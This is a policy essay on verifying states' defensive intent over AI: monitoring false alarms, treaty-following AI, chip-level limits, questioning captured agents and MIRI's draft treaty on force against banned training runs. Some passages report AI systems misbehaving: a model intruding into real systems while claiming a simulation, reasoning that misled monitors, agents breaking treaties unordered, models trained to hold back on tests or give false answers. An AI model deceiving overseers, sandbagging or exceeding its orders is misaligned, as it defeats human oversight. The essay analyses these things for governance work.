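Even a good monitoring system will flag many honest sites if violations are rare. Suppose that 2% of sites break the rules, and that monitors detect 90% of violations but also raise false alarms at 5% of honest sites. Out of 1,000 sites, 18 of the 20 in violation and 49 of the 980 honest ones trigger an alarm. A site that triggers an alarm therefore has only a 27% chance of being in violation (18 out of 67), while a site that doesn't has a 0.2% chance.

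Adding more methods helps only if monitors combine them carefully. With three independent checks of this quality, inspectors would catch 99.9% of violators, but about 14% of honest sites would also set off at least one alarm. Only one in eight of the sites with an alarm would be in violation. If inspectors instead used a second check to confirm alarms from the first, a site that set off both would have an 87% chance of being in violation. Coe and Vaynman's model omits this problem because its monitors can miss a violation but never accuse an innocent state.

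Baker and colleagues recommend responding to an ambiguous alarm in steps, first requesting an explanation, then moving to a focused investigation or a temporary pause in computing. They also suggest that inspectors could, as in nuclear verification, presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate. That rule would discourage stalling, but it would have led observers to the wrong conclusion about Iraq. The rule would be fairer if the state could first offer a less revealing way to answer the same question.

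Confirming a violation does not show who was responsible or why they did it. A company may have broken the rule without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations on their territory, so that a failure to report would suggest complicity. Even a government that cheated knowingly may have done so because it feared that its rival was cheating. If a third of real violations were preparations for aggression, the first alarm in the example would mean only a 9% chance of aggression, and an observer who attacked in response would usually be wrong about intent.

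### Limits that would make aggression impossible

A state would have less need to prove that its intentions are defensive if it were unable to act aggressively. Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantees* for measures that remove a state's ability to exploit a decisive strategic advantage. The table shows how four proposals hold up against four ways such a guarantee might fail.

| Limit | Hidden systems | Retraining | Successor models | Deception |
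|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty in a model's specification | Other models may lack it | Anyone who holds the model can cheaply remove it | The model might help to build one without it | Operators can misdescribe what they are doing |
| Treaty-following AI | The state can use other agents for forbidden work | The state can train the habit away | Each version needs new checks | Operators or hackers can supply false facts |
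| Chips that enforce rules | Older or secretly made chips escape | The chip might block it, if it recognises it | The same rules could apply to new models on the chip | The owner can disguise the work or tamper with the chip |
| Active shields | Other weapons remain free to attack | The owner might replace the software that decides | New weapons may lack the lock | Owner and enemy both gain by fooling the sensors |

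A *model specification* is a document that sets out how a developer's AI should behave. Patell and Guest suggest that American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into these specifications and train their models to refuse help with conquest. The text would be public and easy to produce, so it would be weak evidence about intent. Training also does not make models refuse reliably, and a government with access to the model could undo the training. A public procedure for changing the specification would help somewhat, because a government would have to break its own rules to remove the principle.

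*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes a more ambitious version, in which a state's AI agents would carry out its instructions except when doing so would break a particular treaty. The paper argues that this could ease the transparency–security trade-off, because states would not have to inspect each other's activities so closely if the agents refused to cheat. But the trade-off would return when a rival asked to examine the agents to confirm that they refuse, and to search for hidden ones that don't.

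The proposal could also help observers judge intent. An AI agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to law might break a treaty without orders because it expects the government to benefit. *Treaty-Following AI* calls such agents "henchmen". Other governments could not tell whether anyone had ordered the violation and might assume that officials had. If a state had proved that its usual agents would refuse to break the treaty, a violation would be better evidence that officials had deliberately used other means.

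Treaties on the use of force normally allow self-defence, so a treaty-following agent would also have to judge whether its owner was under attack, mostly from information the owner supplied. In the tests described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 broke into real systems while writing that it was in a simulation. An agent could similarly take part in aggression after wrongly classifying it as lawful self-defence.

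Rules built into chips would be harder to remove than rules learned in training. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (FlexHEGs) are proposed devices that would check what a chip is doing and block forbidden work. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that they could take several years to develop. In a related scheme, a chip would slow down unless it regularly received a new licence. Whoever controls the licences could also cripple another country's AI, which China's regulator said it feared from the H20 chip. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

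Even if a chip worked perfectly, a model with no ability to design weapons could still contribute to general research that later made new weapons possible. To prevent this, a government would have to forbid a great deal of useful science. An AI that obeys a limit might also help to build a successor that does not. In theory, it could refuse to help unless the new model had the same limit, and the new model could do the same with its own successor. But nobody knows how to reliably make a rule that lasts through every generation, and such a rule would persist even if it were mistaken.

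#### Active shields

In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed weapons that could be used only in defence, which he called *active shields*. Traditional defensive weapons can usually be used to attack as well. An active shield would sense its surroundings and unlock only if an enemy had attacked, so its owner could not use it for a first strike. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks that stop individual officers from firing them without authorisation, but an active shield would have to restrain the government that built it.

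The shield would have to detect correctly whether an attack had begun. Its owner could fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep it locked. During negotiations, each side would be tempted to propose tests that it secretly knew how to fool. Shields would also need to make up most of the owner's arsenal, since an aggressive owner could otherwise attack with its other weapons.

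Patell and Guest think a simpler lock based on location might work better. A missile could, for example, disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. The lock would depend only on where the missile was, not on who had started a war. The missile's sensors could still be deceived, but inspectors would have much less to check. But a missile with this lock could not retaliate against the rival's territory, so a state that relies on nuclear deterrence would probably accept the lock on only some of its weapons.

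These limits can reduce the danger of war even if they are imperfect. As in the earlier game of restraint and attack, even a suspicious rival can reasonably wait instead of attacking if a limit is likely enough to hold. The rival would then be safer, even though it had learned nothing about the other side's intentions.

### Questioning the AI

AI may provide evidence of intent that earlier weapons did not, because many AI agents write out their reasoning as they work. Lohn suggests that a victim could question a captured AI about its purpose.

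To question an intruding AI agent about its purpose, a victim would first have to capture it. The agent's model often stays on its owner's servers, leaving only files and traces in the victim's network. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, could not tell which model had attacked them. Even if a victim obtained the whole system, the owner might not have told the AI its real purpose. The hackers who attacked Taiwan told their model that it was conducting an authorised test. If investigators had questioned that model, it could have repeated this false story even if it answered honestly. An owner who expected the agent to be captured could also train it to give a reassuring answer or to blame another country.

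An AI's written reasoning can also mislead its readers, as it misled the monitors that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 records. In *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, drew on 25 expert interviews and a literature review to assess more broadly how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. A victim trying to work out an agent's purpose would depend on that kind of investigation.

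An agent's written reasoning is still worth reading. A plan to destroy a power station is good evidence of the agent's immediate aim, unless someone planted the text. A harmless explanation is weaker evidence, because defensive and aggressive owners would both want their agents to give one.

Investigators who have the whole model could learn more by rerunning it under changed conditions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, than by questioning it. For instance, they could test whether it still tries to enter a hospital's network when the information it is supposedly looking for is elsewhere. Such tests can show what a model tends to do, but a government may have chosen the model for reasons that the model has no information about.

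### Outsiders inside the laboratories

Assessors that a developer lets in voluntarily, as Anthropic did with METR after the Mythos 5 incident, have much better access than the victim of an attack. They may not need to see the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined. The tests relied on hardware features meant to let one party run an agreed program on another's data without seeing the data, though skilled attackers could probably defeat current versions.

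Even with such access, assessors will find it much harder to rule out a capability than to confirm one. Harack and colleagues note that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but will struggle to prove that it lacks one. An assessor who watches a model break into a test network knows that it can do so, but if the model fails, the test may have been poor or the developer may have trained the model to hold back.

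Tests fixed in advance reveal few of a developer's secrets, but their designers have to foresee how the developer might cheat. Human assessors can invent new tests as they go, but they learn more about the developer's work. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually replace human assessors, because inspectors could wipe the agents' memory afterwards. They think it is unclear when agents will be capable and reliable enough.

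Assessors inside a laboratory could help outsiders judge an incident like the intrusion at Hugging Face, because internal records might show them whether anyone had ordered it. They would be less persuasive in Beijing if an American company had chosen them. Baker and colleagues expect an inspected state to trust a third party more readily than a rival. But a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. One compromise they suggest is a national verification office that hires foreign citizens to conduct interviews. A jointly chosen team with access to laboratories in both countries would be more credible, but each government would then face Coe and Vaynman's trade-off again. Assessors who study a company's models may also learn very little about what its government plans to do with them.

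## Rules that declare in advance when force is defensive

Inspectors can find out whether a data centre breaks a limit, but they do not decide how other states may respond. States could decide this in advance with a public rule that also binds whoever enforces it. An observer would then have two reasons to believe that an attack under the rule was defensive. The attacker accepted the rule before knowing who would break it, so the rule is less likely to be a pretext. The attacker has also given up whatever the rule forbids, as a saboteur does when it stops its own comparable training runs.

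Announcing terms in advance is not enough to show that force is defensive. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands it had written expecting Serbia to refuse. Serbia accepted most of them, and Austria-Hungary declared war anyway. The demands applied only to Serbia, so Austria-Hungary gave up nothing by making them.

### From a magazine article to a draft agreement

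In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (*TIME*, March 2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a rule of this kind for AI. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. He added that if the United States adopted the policy first, China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage.

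Some critics took the article as a call for violence. Yudkowsky replies in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that lawful force differs from other violence because people can predict and avoid it. For example, if North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would want the United States and China to warn that they would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He wants such warnings to be blunt because vague ones have contributed to wars. On one view, Hitler took Britain's polite messages about Poland in 1939 as a sign that Britain would not fight.

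Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published a longer, revised version. Its members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic in AI training, and monitor runs above 10^22. They would also declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. These limits would force American and Chinese companies to abandon their largest projects, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks.

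The versions differ most in who governs. In the treaty on the book's website, a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, decides most matters by majority. In the November draft, the council at first has only two members, the United States and China, and both must agree. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 adds that these two may remain its only members. In the version that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026, the two countries still lead the coalition.

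### What Article XII requires

Article XII of the draft sets out when members may use "Protective Actions" to stop superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member may act without the council's prior permission.

| Clause | What the acting state must do | Room it leaves for an aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| Credible evidence | Have credible evidence that someone is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to | The acting state judges its own evidence |
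| Last resort | First try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council | It may skip these in an emergency or when time is short |
| Necessity and proportion | Do no more than the danger requires, and limit harm to civilians | It limits harm only where practical, "subject to mission requirements" |
| Limited aims | Not seek territory, resources, regime change or wider military goals | Little, if the aim requires troops; more, if the aim is to weaken an economy |
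| Public statement | Name its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping | It may wait until "security permits" |
| Ending | Stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, the target gives up the hardware, or the acting state decides that the threat has passed | It may keep hidden access to the target's networks |
| Review | Submit to the council's judgement, which can lead to sanctions or the loss of AI hardware | The judgement comes after the attack |
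| No retaliation | Nothing; the other members promise not to treat the action as aggression | It is safer from reprisals if they accept its account |

An aggressor could easily appear to meet most of these clauses by claiming to have evidence, pleading urgency and publishing a statement about protecting humanity. The public statement requirement also has a serious gap, because Article XII does not require the acting state to publish its evidence.

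The ban on annexation and regime change would be harder for an aggressor to accept, since it rules out much of what aggressors fight for. The conditions for stopping prove little on the day of the attack, but they are also useful because observers can later check whether the attacker stops when they are met.

A 1960 treaty set a similar limit. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the independence of Cyprus, and each reserved the right to act alone, but only to restore the arrangements the treaty had created. In July 1974 a coup backed by the Greek military government overthrew the Cypriot president, and Turkey cited the treaty when it landed troops five days later. The coup's leader lost power within days, but Turkey attacked again in August and took more than a third of the island, where its troops remain. The clause did not restrain Turkey, but it gave observers a clear reason to judge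 the second attack differently from the first.

### Self-defence in international law

Members could promise one another not to object to Protective Actions, but states outside the coalition would judge those actions by the UN Charter. The Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

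Many lawyers accept that a state may also strike first against an imminent attack. They usually take the test from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and set the ship on fire. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force also had to be proportionate to that need.

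Scher and colleagues base Article XII on Article 51 and argue that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence would threaten everyone and could arrive quickly. International lawyers would first object that a training run is not an armed attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that even supplying weapons to rebels in another country was not an armed attack, and a government that trains a model on its own territory has done much less to its neighbours.

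The draft's low limit on training compute also makes it harder to argue that crossing it means an attack is imminent. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a run just over the limit would use about a quarter of the computing used to train a model that already exists. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computing is dangerous. MIRI had also argued, in its critique of MAIM, that early red lines are easier to monitor. Enforcing such an early limit would usually be preventive in the terms used here, although the draft calls it pre-emptive.

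There may also be no attacker. MIRI's main fear is that developers will lose control of a superintelligence, in which case the government responsible would not intend to harm anyone. A separate legal doctrine, called necessity, covers some dangers of this kind. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker wrecked off Cornwall, to burn the oil leaking from it, and no government protested. But the tanker had been abandoned, and lawyers generally agree that necessity cannot excuse aggression against another state.

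The draft's best legal argument relies on a looser definition of imminence. American and British officials have argued, mostly about terrorism, that a state judging imminence may consider how much harm an attack would do and whether it will get another chance to prevent it. If stopping a particular training run were the last chance to prevent a catastrophe, some lawyers might accept force against it. Others would answer, as a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General did in 2004, that a state with good evidence for preventive action should take that evidence to the Security Council, because allowing one state to act alone allows all of them to. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge beside their treaty text that they are not well versed in international law.

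Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the attacks on Iran in June 2025 as precedents. These cases show that states attack weapons programmes, but not that other states accept such attacks as lawful. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the book's website, also cites the limited American strike on Iran as a precedent. But when the attacks resumed in February 2026, President Trump called on Iranians to take over their government, an aim that Article XII would forbid.

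### A banned training run

Suppose a country that never joined the agreement has 5,000 H100 chips in one data centre. An engineer defects and tells a member's intelligence service that a run above the limit has just begun. The time the run needs to reach the limit is

time = limit / (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use)

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a run on 5,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. The draft gives an accused member five days to explain itself, and another 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council has asked for an inspection. A member could therefore cross the limit before inspectors got in, and a non-member has no duty to answer.

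The member that received the warning decides it cannot wait for sanctions to work. It breaks into the data centre's control systems and shuts off the cooling, which ruins many of the chips. It says publicly that it attacked only this site, to stop a banned run, and that it will take no further action if the country gives up the remaining chips or lets inspectors monitor them.

A sceptical third state that trades with both countries can check much of this. It can read the rule and confirm that the attacker accepted it years earlier. Satellite images show the data centre and roughly how much power it used. Diplomats can produce the warnings they gave and any offer of membership. If nearby hospitals kept their power, the damage was probably limited. Most importantly, inspectors' reports show whether the attacker has kept to the same limit at home.

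The third state still has to take the attacker's word on the central question of whether the chips were training a banned model. The owner says they were running a climate simulation. The attack may have destroyed the records, and the attacker wants to keep the engineer's identity secret. The third state also cannot tell whether the attacker learned of the run that week or had known for months and waited until it could claim urgency, and it cannot rule out that the intruders copied the model before they shut off the cooling.

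The attacker could reduce these doubts by interrupting the power instead of ruining the chips, so that the records survived. It could also let neutral investigators question the engineer in private. The accused country, for its part, could open the site to inspection. A refusal would be weak evidence of guilt, as it was with Iraq in the 1990s.

Under the draft, a technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China, but other members are not guaranteed the same information. A third state might therefore have to judge by whether those two countries interpret the evidence the same way.

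### The Cuban quarantine

President Kennedy's quarantine of Cuba in 1962 met several of Article XII's conditions. In September he had warned publicly that the "gravest issues" would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. American aircraft photographed missile sites there in October, and Kennedy announced that the navy would turn back ships carrying offensive weapons to the island. The official list of prohibited cargo covered missiles, bombers, warheads and their equipment, but not food or fuel. On 25 October the American ambassador showed the photographs to the UN Security Council.

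The United States also asked its neighbours for support, and on 23 October the Organization of American States recommended action, including force, to stop the weapons. No member voted against. The State Department's lawyers chose to rely on this vote rather than Article 51 because they worried that if the United States called the missiles grounds for self-defence, other countries could say the same about any threatening deployment near them. The vote did not settle whether the action was legal, because the UN Charter requires the Security Council to authorise enforcement by regional bodies, and Cuba's government had been shut out of the organisation that January.

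The United States kept to the condition it had set for ending the quarantine. Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships for American aircraft to photograph. Kennedy lifted the quarantine on 20 November, after the Soviet Union had also agreed to remove its bombers.

Observers still had reasons for doubt. The United States had backed an invasion of Cuba the year before, and it had missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border, so it was enforcing a rule that it did not follow itself. Kennedy agreed to withdraw the missiles from Turkey but kept the agreement secret, so the public could not count it as evidence of restraint.

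A similar operation against an AI project would be harder to justify in public, because people could not tell from photographs what a data centre was for. The quarantine also gave Soviet captains time to turn back, whereas a cyberattack on a running cluster would give its owner no such chance. Stopping a shipment of chips would be a closer parallel, and observers could judge it more easily because they could examine the cargo afterwards.

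### Who consented and who judges

One reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-member that has not attacked anyone. States did not sign one even to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each built a bomb without violating it. MIRI's draft would allow force against countries that never joined and countries that had left. To withdraw, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters.

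MIRI replies that most countries would have good reasons to join, including access to the coalition's computing power and technical help for poorer members. Countries that refused would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and only then the seizure or disabling of their hardware. MIRI's post "The Coalition" compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain declaring that they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives.

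The comparison with an alliance is only partly convincing, because an alliance such as NATO promises to respond to an attack, while this coalition would respond to research. But the coalition's breadth would be evidence of defensive intent, since China would be unlikely to approve an American attack meant to secure American dominance. China's approval would be less reassuring to India or Brazil, because the United States and China could both gain from keeping everyone else's AI weak.

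The United States and China would also be judging their own cases. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that states often make exceptions to the rules they claim to follow, and the November draft would make this easy for the two leaders. If the council acts only by consensus, either country can block a finding that it misused force. A third state then couldn't infer that an American attack was justified from the council's failure to condemn it, because the United States could block condemnation either way.

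An endorsement would be more informative, since it would need China's vote. Suppose a third state thinks there is a 30% chance that an American attack was justified, and expects China to endorse 60% of justified attacks and 10% of unjustified ones. An endorsement would raise the third state's confidence that the attack was justified to 72%, and a refusal would lower it to 16%.

The 15-member council in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty would be a better judge, because an attacker could not block a majority with its own vote. But the United States and China might refuse to join a body that could rule against them. If they insist on consensus, the agreement could still presume that an attack was unjustified unless the council endorsed it within, say, 30 days. An attacker would then need its main rival's vote for the attack to count as justified.
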